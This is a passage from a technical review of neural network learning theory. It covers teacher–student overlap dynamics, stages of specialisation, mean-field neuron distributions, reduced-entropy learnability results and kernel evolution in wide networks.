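The second moments are harder. Their equations contain sums over triples of neurons, such as Σ Tᵢⱼ Rᵢₘ Rⱼₘ, which the moments alone do not determine. Zhou and colleagues deal with these sums by an assumption that they call Gaussian closure. Any fixed number of overlaps, apart from a neuron's overlap with itself, are supposed to have a joint Gaussian distribution. A student–teacher overlap then has mean R⁽¹⁾/N and variance R⁽²⁾/N − (R⁽¹⁾/N)². Two overlaps with no neuron in common are uncorrelated, and two that share a neuron have a covariance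 of 1/d times the overlap between the other two neurons. For Gaussian variables the average of any product follows from the covariances of pairs, so each triple sum reduces to a function of the first and second moments. The result is

R⁽²⁾(t+1) = R⁽²⁾ + (4ημ₂²/d²) [ T⁽²⁾ − S⁽²⁾ + (d/N) R⁽²⁾(S⁽²⁾ − R⁽²⁾) ]

S⁽²⁾(t+1) = S⁽²⁾ + (8ημ₂²/d²) [ 2(R⁽²⁾ − S⁽²⁾) + (d/N)(R⁽²⁾ + T⁽²⁾ − 2S⁽²⁾) + (d/N) S⁽²⁾(S⁽²⁾ − R⁽²⁾) ].

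All changes stop when R⁽²⁾ and S⁽²⁾ both equal T⁽²⁾. The prefactor is of order η/d², so this stage takes about d²/η examples. This scaling is expected because the student has to learn a weight covariance with about d²/2 distinct entries.

The Gaussian assumption is correct for large networks at random initialisation. Later in training, the evidence for it is numerical: histograms of the overlaps stay Gaussian until specialisation begins. Zhou and colleagues also point out a gap in the argument. A triple sum runs over about N³ combinations of neurons, and the rule may fail for the whole sum even if any fixed number of overlaps has a Gaussian distribution.

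The predictions are nevertheless accurate. In networks with N = 400 and d = 100, the equations for the two moments reproduced the test error from the start of training to the end of the quadratic stage, for both ReLU and its smooth variant ELU. For an activation function with only linear and quadratic components, they reproduced the entire training run, down to zero error. Tanh has a quadratic coefficient of zero, so training with it has no quadratic stage, and the error stays flat after the linear stage.

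By the end of this stage, a ReLU student has eliminated about 97% of its initial error. But it has learned only the quadratic approximation of the teacher, which a fixed kernel would also learn from about d² examples.

### Equal weight covariance without matching neurons

Three neurons are enough to show how the student can match the quadratic part of the teacher while none of its neurons resembles a teacher neuron. Let the teacher's pre-activations be h₁, h₂ and h₃, and let the student's be

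(2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃)/3, (2h₂ + 2h₃ − h₁)/3 and (2h₃ + 2h₁ − h₂)/3.

For any input, the three student pre-activations sum to h₁ + h₂ + h₃ and their squares sum to h₁² + h₂² + h₃². The two networks therefore have identical linear and quadratic parts and differ only in higher-degree terms. For example, when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = h₃ = 0, the cubes of the pre-activations sum to 1 in the teacher and about 0.56 in the student. If the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal, each student neuron has an overlap of 2/3 with two of them and −1/3 with the third, so it does not match any single teacher neuron.

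WᵀW equals W*ᵀW* whenever W = OW*, where O is any rotation or reflection that mixes the N neurons. Matching the linear part too restricts O only slightly. In a wide network, a typical O makes each student neuron a mixture of all N teacher neurons, with overlaps of about 1/√N, so no single overlap stands out. The covariance therefore determines the input directions that the teacher's neurons jointly use, but not the individual neurons.

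### Specialisation and its cost

The remaining error comes from components of degree three and above. Let r be the lowest of these degrees at which σ has a nonzero coefficient, so r = 3 for tanh and ELU and r = 4 for ReLU. The strength of the degree-r component is ε² = μᵣ²/r!, which is only 0.0066 for ReLU.

Zhou and colleagues follow the largest overlap ω between a given student neuron and any teacher neuron. On average it changes in each step by about

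(2rηε²/(Nd)) ωʳ⁻¹ − (2η²ε²aL/(Nd)) ω,

where a is the average of σ′(z)² and L is a constant of order one. The first term is the pull towards the teacher neuron. The second is a shrinkage that comes from the noise of single-example gradients, together with the rescaling of the weights after each step.

The largest of N Gaussian overlaps starts at about √(log N/N), above the typical 1/√N. If we ignore the shrinkage, integrating the first term from this starting value gives a specialisation time of order N^(1+r/2)/(log N)^((r−2)/2) at a fixed learning rate. The shrinkage must not exceed the pull at the start, which limits the learning rate. The largest admissible rate falls as (log N/N)^((r−2)/2), and training at that rate takes on the order of Nʳ/(log N)ʳ⁻² examples.

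The table shows the factor by which the number of examples grows when N and d both double. The factors for specialisation include the logarithms, calculated for an increase from N = 280 to N = 560.

| Stage | Order of examples needed | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part | d/η | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic part | d²/η | 4 | 4 |
| Specialisation, η fixed | N^(1+r/2)/(log N)^((r−2)/2) | 5.3 | 7.1 |
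| Specialisation, largest admissible η | Nʳ/(log N)ʳ⁻² | 7.1 | 12.7 |

Without the logarithms, the specialisation factors would be 5.7 and 8 at a fixed learning rate, and 8 and 16 at the largest admissible one. Doubling N and d multiplies the number of weights by only four, so in every case larger networks need more examples per weight before they specialise. The factors are smaller at a fixed learning rate, but the fixed-rate formula stops applying once N is large enough, because the largest admissible rate keeps falling as N grows and eventually drops below the fixed rate.

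A single student neuron with information exponent r needs only about dʳ⁻¹ examples to learn from a single teacher neuron. The additional factor of N arises because each neuron in a wide student must learn one of N teacher neurons from their combined output, and each teacher neuron contributes very little to that output.

A fixed kernel learns the degrees one at a time and needs about dᵏ examples for degree k, whereas a student neuron that has aligned with a teacher neuron fits all the higher degrees at once. In simulations, the moments of degree three and above grow together, which is when a student with Gaussian inputs can begin to outperform a kernel.

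These time estimates depend on an assumption that doesn't follow from Gaussian closure. At the start, the pull towards one teacher neuron is no larger than the random influence of all the others, which could in principle cancel it. Zhou and colleagues assumed that this influence doesn't cancel the pull on average, and checked this in simulations.

### Quadratic shielding

Zhou and colleagues measured the onset of specialisation, the time at which student neurons begin to align with teacher neurons, in networks with N = d, up to a width of 560, for r = 3, 4, 5 and 6. They used activation functions with linear, quadratic and degree-r components and kept the learning rate at 0.1. For all four values of r, this time grew with N as the fixed-rate formula predicts. They did not test the scaling at the largest admissible learning rate.

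The agreement is better than expected, given that the formula ignores gradient noise and the learning rate was not reduced as the networks grew. Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation they call quadratic shielding.

The gradient on one example is the student's error times the derivative of its output with respect to the weights. On the plateau, the error is proportional to ε, but the derivative includes the linear and quadratic parts of the student, which are much larger. The contributions of these parts average to zero over many inputs, because the remaining error is uncorrelated with any linear or quadratic function, but they do not cancel on a single input. The average gradient is therefore proportional to ε², while the noise from individual examples is proportional to ε, so its variance is proportional to ε².

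Most of these kicks, however, push the weights in directions that spoil the match between the two networks' linear and quadratic parts. The student relearns those parts within about d²/η examples, long before it specialises, which undoes these kicks. Noise accumulates only in directions that leave the linear and quadratic parts unchanged. In those directions the derivative is itself proportional to ε, and the variance is proportional to ε⁴. The lower variance raises the admissible learning rate and shortens specialisation by a factor of a/ε², about 75 for ReLU, but it does not change the power of N.

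To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained 16 copies of one student with N = d = 100 from the same weights on the plateau, each on different random inputs, and measured how fast their overlaps diverged. The spread grew in proportion to ε² over short intervals and to ε⁴ over intervals longer than the roughly 25,000 steps needed to relearn the quadratic part. This is good evidence for the mechanism in networks of this size, although the calculation of the factor assumes that the student always matches the teacher's linear and quadratic parts exactly.

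### After specialisation

How student neurons specialise depends on the activation function. ReLU has only even components above the linear one, so a student neuron can align with a teacher neuron or point in the opposite direction, and both reduce the error equally at first. Since the readout weights are fixed, a change of sign cannot correct neurons that point the wrong way, and the student stays stuck in an imperfect solution. With tanh, some student neurons temporarily point in opposite directions and cancel out, but they all end up aligned with teacher neurons. ELU has both odd and even components and avoids both problems. Several student neurons may also align with the same teacher neuron for a while.

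The overlaps have a closed description only if training skips the specialisation transition. Zhou and colleagues started an ELU student with each neuron already partly aligned with its own teacher neuron. Five quantities were then enough to predict the whole training run: the first and second moments of R and S, and the average overlap of matched pairs. A student with random initial weights has no matched pairs until it specialises, and the overlaps then form a changing mixture of a Gaussian bulk and outliers.

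The restriction to Gaussian inputs affects the timescales as well as the mathematics, because correlations in the inputs can lower the effective information exponent and speed up learning. Reusing examples can do the same. Dandi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a two-layer network trained this way can learn directions that are hard to learn with online training. Zhou and colleagues defend the online setting because it is close to how large language models are trained, with most text appearing only once or twice. Their analysis also leaves out trainable readouts and deeper networks. Overlaps with the teacher can be measured only if the teacher is known, and nobody knows the teacher for an image classifier or a language model.

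### How much data specialisation requires at equilibrium

Slow specialisation under gradient descent could mean that the examples contain too little information about individual teacher neurons, or that the algorithm makes poor use of them. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations by studying a Bayesian student at equilibrium. The student knows the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the level of label noise, and samples its own weights from the Gibbs posterior. Averaging the predictions of such students gives the lowest average error that any method can achieve from the same data. The number of examples P and the number of weights both grow in proportion to d².

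When P/d² is below a threshold, the student learns the quadratic part of the teacher but has no appreciable overlap with any of the teacher's neurons. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal, because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or each +1 or −1. Above the threshold, the student specialises and the error depends on the distribution of the weights. These phases correspond to the stages before and after specialisation in online training. In both settings, the components of degree three and above act as noise until the student's neurons align with the teacher's. If the activation function is purely quadratic and the weights are Gaussian, the student never specialises, because every rotation of the teacher's neurons fits the labels equally well.

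The teacher's readout weights can differ here, and they determine the order in which the student learns the teacher's neurons. A neuron with a larger readout weight affects the labels more, so the student needs less data to align with it. If the readout weights take the values ±3/√5 and ±1/√5 equally often, there are two separate transitions as P grows. A continuous range of weights produces an unbroken sequence of transitions, and equal weights produce a single transition at which almost all neurons specialise together. Specialisation also occurs at equilibrium in narrow networks, where it can be sudden or gradual, as *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* and *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) show.

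In a simulation of the universal phase, Barbier and colleagues initialized a ReLU student with d = 200 and N = 100 at the teacher's weights, then sampled the posterior for P = d² = 40,000 examples. With equal readout weights, the student drifted away from this exact solution until the overlap moments of degree three and above vanished, because vastly more weight settings elsewhere fit the data about as well. In a similar network with Gaussian readout weights and three times as many examples, the student stayed aligned with the teacher.

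In principle, then, on the order of d² examples are enough to identify the teacher's neurons. Online gradient descent needs on the order of d³ or d⁴ examples at its largest admissible learning rate, so most of the delay is due to the algorithm. Reusing a dataset of order d² doesn't easily remove this delay. In ReLU networks with equal readout weights, a standard posterior sampler started from random weights stayed in the universal solution even where the specialised one was better, and the Adam optimiser reached a similar error. Some runs found the specialised solution, but their training time grew exponentially with d. For tanh with equal readout weights, the sampler reached the specialised solution from random weights at the sizes tested, and for Gaussian readout weights the evidence was inconclusive.

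Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact, although they closely match simulations. They assume that the outputs of students sampled from the posterior are jointly Gaussian, and they replace the true distribution of the weight covariance with a simpler one that has the same average overlap. In the one case with a known exact solution, quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, the formulas wrongly predict specialisation when applied directly, although the main quantity in the calculation is off by less than 1%.

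A follow-up paper, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), extends the equilibrium theory to networks with several hidden layers. As the amount of data increases, the layers closest to the input specialise first and the deeper ones follow. Within each layer, some neurons specialise before others. As in two-layer networks, training algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions that the theory also predicts.

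## The distribution of neurons in very wide networks

Overlaps describe a network neuron by neuron, and measuring them requires a known teacher. A very wide network can be described without a list of neurons or a teacher. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so it is enough to know what fraction of the neurons have weights in each region of weight space. At infinite width, these fractions become a probability distribution ρ over the weights of a single neuron.

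Several groups developed this description in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*; Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. Physicists call such a theory mean-field because each particle responds only to the average effect of all the others.

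### The equation for the neuron distribution

Under mean-field scaling, the output is a plain average over neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ψ(x; θᵢ), with ψ(x; θ) = a σ(w·x/√d).

Here θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ) stands for all D = d + 1 weights of neuron i. Inserting this average into the test error and expanding the square gives

E = ⟨y²⟩ + (2/N) Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

V(θ) = −⟨y ψ(x; θ)⟩

U(θ, θ′) = ⟨ψ(x; θ) ψ(x; θ′)⟩

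where ⟨ ⟩ is again an average over inputs. This looks like the energy of a gas whose N particles have positions θᵢ. The potential V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the target, and the interaction U is high for two neurons with similar outputs, so neurons that do the same job repel each other.

Differentiating E with respect to the weights of one neuron gives (2/N)∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ), where

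Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′ = −⟨(y − f) ψ(x; θ)⟩.

The other neurons enter only through the combined output f. A neuron lowers its Ψ by correlating with the part of the target that the whole network still gets wrong. With a learning rate of N/2, the factor 2/N cancels and gradient flow becomes

dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ).

To get an equation for ρ, take any smooth function F of one neuron's weights and average it over the neurons. The chain rule gives the rate of change of this average as −∫ ρ ∇F·∇Ψ dθ. Integrating by parts moves the derivative off F, and because F was arbitrary,

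∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

This is the continuity equation of fluid dynamics. Neurons flow through weight space with velocity −∇Ψ, and none appear or disappear. The equation is nonlinear because ρ determines f, which determines the velocity.

The distribution ρ therefore has closure. It is also sufficient, since it determines f and hence the test error. It has structure, since it shows which features the neurons compute. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) points out that the equation is equivalent to gradient flow even at finite N, where ρ is a set of N points. In the infinite-width limit, ρ can be smooth and no longer depends on the random draw of the initial weights.

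The same paper multiplies the output by a constant α and divides the neurons' velocity by α. As α grows, the network approaches the lazy regime.

### Solving the equation by symmetry

The equation is hard to solve because ρ is a function of D variables. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, D is 785, and no computer can store a grid in that many dimensions. In general, the practical way to solve the equation is to simulate many neurons, which amounts to training a wide network. Solving the equation takes less computation than training the network only when the data have a symmetry.

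Mei and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean and different spreads, so the label depends only on the length of the input x. If the initial ρ is the same in all directions, it stays that way during training, and the only unknown is the distribution of the lengths of the weight vectors, which is a function of one variable however large d is. This simplification requires the infinite-width limit, because no finite set of neurons has full rotational symmetry. Still, in a network with 800 neurons and 40 inputs, the histogram of lengths followed the one-variable equation closely throughout training.

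When the two spreads are not too different, the best ρ distributes the neurons evenly over a sphere. The feature that solves the task is the length of x. No single neuron computes it, because each responds to only one direction, but the average over all the neurons depends only on this length.

In a harder version of the task, the classes differed only within a 60-dimensional subspace of the 320-dimensional input space, and the network had ReLU neurons with trainable readout weights and offsets. Four numbers are enough to describe each neuron: the readout weight, the offset, and the lengths of the incoming weight vector's components inside and outside the subspace. The equation for these four variables reproduced the long plateaus in the test error. With a non-monotone activation function, training reached a low error from one initial weight scale but got stuck at a high error from another,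 as the equation predicted.

For a target that depends on one direction in input space, *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) reduces the problem to two variables per neuron, its readout weight and its overlap with that direction. The unknown is the joint distribution of these variables across neurons. The overlap variable links this theory to the overlaps of teacher–student networks.

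### Propagation of chaos

At initialisation the neurons are independent random draws. Training couples them, because each neuron moves in a field that all of them create. In a wide network this field is an average over so many neurons that it hardly fluctuates, so any fixed number of neurons remain nearly independent, each with distribution ρ at time t. Probability theorists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

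Mei and colleagues prove it for online training with step size ε, under conditions that include a bounded output for each neuron. With high probability, the error of the network and the error predicted by the equation differ, up to time t, by at most a constant times

e^{Ct} · √(max(1/N, ε)) · √(D + log(N/ε)).

The bound is small only when N is much larger than D and the step size is much smaller than 1/D. A network with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs doesn't meet these conditions, because with ε = 1/N the product of the two square roots is about 0.9, before including the constant and the exponential. With 100,000 neurons, the product is about 0.09. In the extensive-width limit, N/d stays fixed, so the bound never becomes small. The overlap moments of Zhou and colleagues address this case, which the theorem leaves open.

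The bound is loose for particular problems, as the good agreement at 800 neurons and 320 inputs shows. In general, though, Mei and colleagues don't expect to improve its exponential growth with t, because the theorem also covers unstable training, in which a small initial difference between two runs grows exponentially.

If two wide networks train on the same task from different random initial weights, their neurons are samples from nearly the same ρ, so we can pair each neuron in the first network with a similar neuron in the second. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses this to prove that, once the second network's neurons are reordered to match their pairs in the first, the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

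### The stationary law under noise and weight decay

Now add weight decay of strength λ and random noise of temperature τ to the motion of each neuron:

dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ) − λθᵢ + √(2τ) ξᵢ(t).

The noise adds a diffusion term τ∇²ρ to the equation for ρ. In equilibrium the drift and the diffusion cancel at every point, so ρ∇(Ψ + λ|θ|²/2) = −τ∇ρ. Dividing by ρ and integrating gives

ρ(θ) = (1/Z) exp{ −[Ψ(θ; ρ) + λ|θ|²/2]/τ },

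where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a self-consistency equation like m = tanh(Jm/T) for the magnet. The distribution ρ creates the field Ψ, and independent neurons in that field must again have the distribution ρ.

When λ = τ, the weight-decay factor is the standard Gaussian prior. The law then describes a neuron in the Gibbs posterior of a very wide network, provided that Ψ is computed from the P training examples and τ = NT/P. When T falls as 1/N, τ doesn't depend on the width.

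One can see the feature learning in this formula by separating the readout weight from the incoming weights. Let r(w) = ⟨(y − f) σ(h)⟩ be the correlation between the remaining error and the activation of a neuron with incoming weights w. Since Ψ = −a r(w), completing the square in a gives

a given w: Gaussian with mean r(w)/τ and variance one

ρ(w) ∝ exp(−|w|²/2) · exp( r(w)²/(2τ²) ).

The last factor raises the probability of incoming weights whose feature is useful. With τ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 makes a weight vector about 7 times as probable as one of the same length with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.3 makes it 90 times as probable. More data lowers τ, and in high dimensions this reweighting can appear abruptly.

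The remaining error y − f cannot vanish completely. If it did, r(w) would be zero everywhere and the neurons would return to the prior, under which the average output is zero. A small part of the target must stay unlearned so that the resulting error can counteract the effect of weight decay and noise on the neurons.

### Test neurons in a trained background

One way to test the self-consistency condition is to train a wide network, freeze it, and then train new neurons in the background field it supplies, with no interaction between them. If the theory is right, the new neurons should have the same distribution as the old ones.

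The result is easy to plot for two-dimensional inputs, because each neuron's incoming weights are a point in the plane. When a two-layer network with a bounded, piecewise-linear activation function is trained on unlimited data, these points form a clover leaf. Their distribution is clearly not Gaussian, so the network is outside the lazy regime. The network is then frozen, and 2,048 single neurons are trained from independent random starts, each on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. These neurons form the same clover leaf, and a network assembled from them has nearly the same loss as the original.

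In the wrong background, such as a network closer to a Gaussian process, the test neurons don't reproduce the background's distribution. The experiment is a useful check on the idea that neurons are independent given the field, but it relies on a visual comparison of the distributions and covers only the easiest case, a two-layer network with two inputs.

Neurons that are independent in this sense can still cooperate. The background can contain several clusters of neurons with different functions, and a new neuron joins one of them because the field already reflects what the other neurons compute.

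### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The test error is a convex function of ρ, which means that the error of a mixture of two distributions is never larger than the same weighted average of their errors. The error therefore has no bad local minima, but a wide network can still fail to reach the lowest possible error. Mei and colleagues explain that this is because gradient descent moves neurons continuously and cannot remove them from one region and create them in another. If the neurons form two separate clusters, the fraction in each cluster stays fixed for as long as the clusters remain apart.

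Training without noise can therefore stop wherever ∇Ψ is zero at every neuron. ρ is optimal if every neuron lies at a global minimum of Ψ, which is a much stronger condition.

Chizat and Bach show that a sufficiently spread-out initialisation avoids the bad stopping points. In their argument for ReLU-like networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its readout weight multiplies its output by four, so Ψ is also multiplied by four when the distance from the origin doubles along any ray. Suppose training converged to a distribution that was not optimal. Then Ψ would be negative in some direction, and any neuron pointing that way would keep growing, since moving outwards lowers Ψ further. If the initial neurons cover every direction, some always remain near that direction, and their growth contradicts the assumed convergence.

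The theorem assumes that training converges, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient width. It also requires neurons to cover every direction, which only an infinite set can do. Gradient flow is not properly defined for ReLU because of its kink, so the ReLU result applies to a modified network that uses the signed square of each weight and fixed signs in the readout.

Small experiments were more encouraging than the theorem alone. When a teacher with 4 ReLU neurons supplied the labels, a student with 5 neurons failed to find a good solution, but students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded. On several synthetic problems, Chizat and Bach needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution contains. Letting the neurons move is valuable because fixing them on a grid and training only the readout takes a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

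Noise removes the need for a special initialisation, because diffusion lets neurons reach all of parameter space. With weight decay and bounded outputs, Mei and colleagues prove that ρ converges to a unique stationary law, whose test error exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times Dτ. The convergence time doesn't depend on the width, but their proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with D. The width that the theorem requires in turn grows exponentially with the convergence time, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a general task with hundreds of inputs.

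### Why deeper networks are harder

A neuron in a two-layer network has d + 1 weights however wide the network is. A neuron in the second hidden layer has N incoming weights, so the space on which its distribution would be defined grows with the network. Each of those weights also belongs to two neurons, the one that sends a signal and the one that receives it, so the neurons can no longer be treated as separate particles.

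*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2020) deals with this by giving each neuron a random label that it keeps throughout training. A weight between two hidden layers is then a function of two labels and of time. In the two-layer case, the equation for ρ follows from this more general description.

Another approach describes a neuron by its pre-activation on each input, a list that doesn't get longer as the network gets wider. Successive layers then influence one another through their kernels, which change during training. As Simon and colleagues recount, Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and Yang and Hu in 2021 found that reducing the output scale makes infinitely wide networks of any depth learn features.

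### Reduced entropy

Real networks have finite width, so it matters whether they can learn the same targets as infinitely wide ones. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that, for Bayesian networks, any target that can be learned at infinite width can also be learned by a network of reasonable size. The paper measures a target's difficulty by the probability that a random, untrained network computes it.

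The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target lies between −1 and 1. The network has a fixed number of layers, Gaussian prior weights and mean-field scaling. Let Prob(E ≤ ε) be the probability that a network drawn from the prior has a test error of at most ε. This probability shrinks exponentially with the width, and its rate of decay is the reduced entropy:

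s(y, ε) = lim sup −(1/N) log Prob(E ≤ ε), as N → ∞.

If s is 3, about one in e³⁰⁰⁰ random networks of width 1,000 computes the target to the required accuracy. Dividing by N makes s a per-neuron quantity, so one can compare it across widths. The reduced entropy is finite for every target, because a large enough network can memorise all 2ᵈ inputs, but for some targets it may be exponentially large in d.

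The main theorem concerns families of targets, one for each d. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of d, which is the usual line in complexity theory between feasible and infeasible sizes. The following statements are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network drawn from the Gibbs posterior reaches vanishing test error from a polynomial number of examples.
- A network of polynomial width, drawn from its own Gibbs posterior, does the same.
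- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with vanishing error.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial.

The product of all d inputs depends only on their sum, which has d + 1 possible values, so a two-layer network can compute it with about d steep steps placed between these values. The theorem implies that an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn the product from a polynomial number of examples, whereas a fixed rotation-invariant kernel already needs nearly a billion for an accurate fit when d is 31.

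### Shrinking and cloning networks

One half of the proof constructs a small network from an infinitely wide one with low reduced entropy. For two layers, it is enough to sample N₀ neurons from ρ, because the average of their outputs differs from f by an amount of order 1/√N₀. In a deeper network, a neuron in a later layer takes input from the whole layer below, and sampling removes most of that layer, so one must construct new incoming weights that give nearly the same pre-activations from the remaining neurons.

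Vaintrob and Hänni use the kernel of the layer below to decide what the new weights must preserve. Before the network sees any data, the pre-activations of a neuron across all 2ᵈ inputs are jointly Gaussian, with this kernel as their covariance. The activations are at most one in size, so the kernel's eigenvalues add up to at most one, and at most 1/λ₀ eigenvectors can have eigenvalues above a cutoff λ₀. For a cutoff of 0.0001, that is at most 10,000 directions, regardless of the number of inputs. The directions above the cutoff are called active, and the rest are called lazy.

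The construction uses the sampled neurons to reproduce the learned pre-activations in the active directions, with an error of order 1/√N₀. It discards the learned values in the lazy directions and draws new ones from the prior. This replacement changes a neuron's average activation at any input by at most c√λ₀, where c measures how strongly the data act on the lazy directions. If the reduced entropy is polynomial, so is c, and a polynomial number of active directions is enough to make the change small.

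Deleting the lazy part would change the output, because the output depends on the variance of the lazy values, though not much on the individual values. For example, suppose the activation function is the error function and the active part of the pre-activation is 1. Without a lazy part, the activation is 0.84. If the lazy part is random with variance one, the average activation is erf(1/√3), or about 0.59.

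The small network's output is within a chosen tolerance of the infinite network's at every possible input. This is a stronger condition than having a similar average error, and the theorem's bound on the number of training examples depends on it. Networks of polynomial size with bounded weights form a class small enough that a polynomial number of examples is enough to estimate the test error of every member at once. The infinite network is close to a member of this class at every input, so its training error is also a reliable estimate of its test error.

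The other half of the proof starts from a small network with W neurons per layer and copies it into a wide one with N = Wm neurons per layer. Each neuron becomes m clones, and each weight between hidden layers becomes an m × m block whose entries all equal the original weight divided by √m, to fit the scaling. The wide network computes exactly the same function as the small one.

Clones in the layer below have nearly equal activations, so only the average weight from each group of clones matters. The construction therefore constrains W group averages, along with d first-layer weights and one readout weight, and leaves all other directions random. Fixing all the incoming weights of each clone would be far too improbable under the prior, since their number grows with N. With only the averages constrained, the negative log prior probability per neuron is polynomial in W and d, and so is the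 reduced entropy.

Cloning also shows that a target learnable from n examples can't have a high reduced entropy. A network of width of order n can fit any n labels. Cloning this network shows that a Gibbs posterior trained on n examples differs from the prior by only a polynomial amount per neuron. If networks from this posterior usually have a low test error, then random networks from the prior must have a low test error with probability at least e^(−N·polynomial), which is the required bound.

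### The scope of the theorem

The bounds are polynomial only at fixed depth, because their exponents grow with the number of layers. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that the constants are practical. They take the existence of the infinite-width limit from earlier work and defer the general analysis of finite networks with superpolynomial width to a companion paper.

The theorem describes the Gibbs posterior but does not show that gradient descent finds it. Gradient descent's result can differ greatly from the posterior, as the exponentially long training runs in the work of Barbier and colleagues show. Needing only a polynomial number of examples does not limit how long a sampler must run.

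The result also concerns functions more than features. It guarantees that a small network exists with the same outputs as the infinite one, and the proof builds that network partly from the infinite network's neurons. But a typical small network trained on the same data may not have these neurons. A narrow network could use one neuron for a task that a wide network spreads over thousands, and both could compute the same function.

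### Comparing trained networks across widths

Experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training behaves consistently across widths. Nikhil Vyas, Alexander Atanasov and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2023, using networks scaled so that features change at every width. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, sufficiently wide networks had the same loss curves throughout training and agreed in their predictions on individual test images. Their internal representations and pre-activation distributions were also consistent, so networks of realistic width were already close to the infinite-width limit on this task.

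On ImageNet and in language modelling, the networks agreed early in training but differed later. Part of the difference came from the random initial weights, which cause variance in the output proportional to 1/N. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this part. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network, so narrowness also caused a systematic error. An infinite-width theory can describe the early part of such a run, but its predictions become less accurate as training continues and the task requires finer distinctions.

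The output scale also matters at finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a ReLU network with 200 neurons learns from a teacher with three neurons. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grow and cluster around the teacher's directions, but with a multiplier of 30 the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. Comparisons across widths therefore have to adjust the output scale to the width N.

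## Kernels that change during gradient descent

Dynamical mean-field theory describes each neuron by the list of its pre-activations on the P training inputs and follows these lists through training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts that physicists developed the method for spin glasses, which are magnets with random couplings. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) applied it to feature learning in networks of any depth.

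The network's output is f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(hᵢ(x)), where the sum runs over the last hidden layer, and the learning rate is γ₀²N. The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Setting γ₀ = 1 gives mean-field scaling, and letting γ₀ go to zero gives the lazy regime.

### Two kernels for every layer

The feature kernel of hidden layer l compares the activations for input x at time t with those for input x′ at time t′:

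K⁽ˡ⁾(x, t; x′, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x, t)) σ(hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x′, t′))

The gradient kernel does the same for each neuron's influence on the output. Let gᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x, t) = γ₀N ∂f(x)/∂hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x), where the factor γ₀N keeps this influence of order one. Then

G⁽ˡ⁾(x, t; x′, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x, t) gᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(x′, t′).

A weight from neuron j in layer l to neuron i in the next layer affects the output in proportion to gᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ σ(hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾). The tangent kernel multiplies these effects at two inputs and sums over all weights. Summing over i gives a gradient kernel and summing over j gives a feature kernel, so with the learning rate absorbed into Θ,

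Θ(x, x′; t) = Σₗ G⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, t; x′, t) K⁽ˡ⁾(x, t; x′, t).

The sum starts at l = 0, where K⁽⁰⁾ is x·x′/d, and ends at the last hidden layer, where the gradient factor is one. The outputs obey df(x)/dt = Σₚ Θ(x, xₚ; t) Δₚ(t), where Δₚ = yₚ − f(xₚ) is the remaining error on example p. This is the lazy equation with a kernel that depends on time. It holds for new inputs as well as training inputs, so the kernels are enough to determine the test error.

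### A random process for one neuron

To see why the kernels also have closure, split each weight matrix into its initial value and the gradient steps made since. The gradient steps contribute

γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σₚ Δₚ(s) K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x, t; xₚ, s) gᵢ⁽ˡ⁾(xₚ, s)

to the pre-activation of neuron i. An error on example p at an earlier time s moves the neuron's response to x in proportion to the similarity between x now and xₚ then, as the layer below represents them. That is why the theory needs kernels at pairs of times.

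The initial weights are harder to deal with because the network uses the same random matrix to send activations forward and, transposed, to send gradients backward. After some training, the activations in the layer below therefore depend on the matrix that multiplies them.

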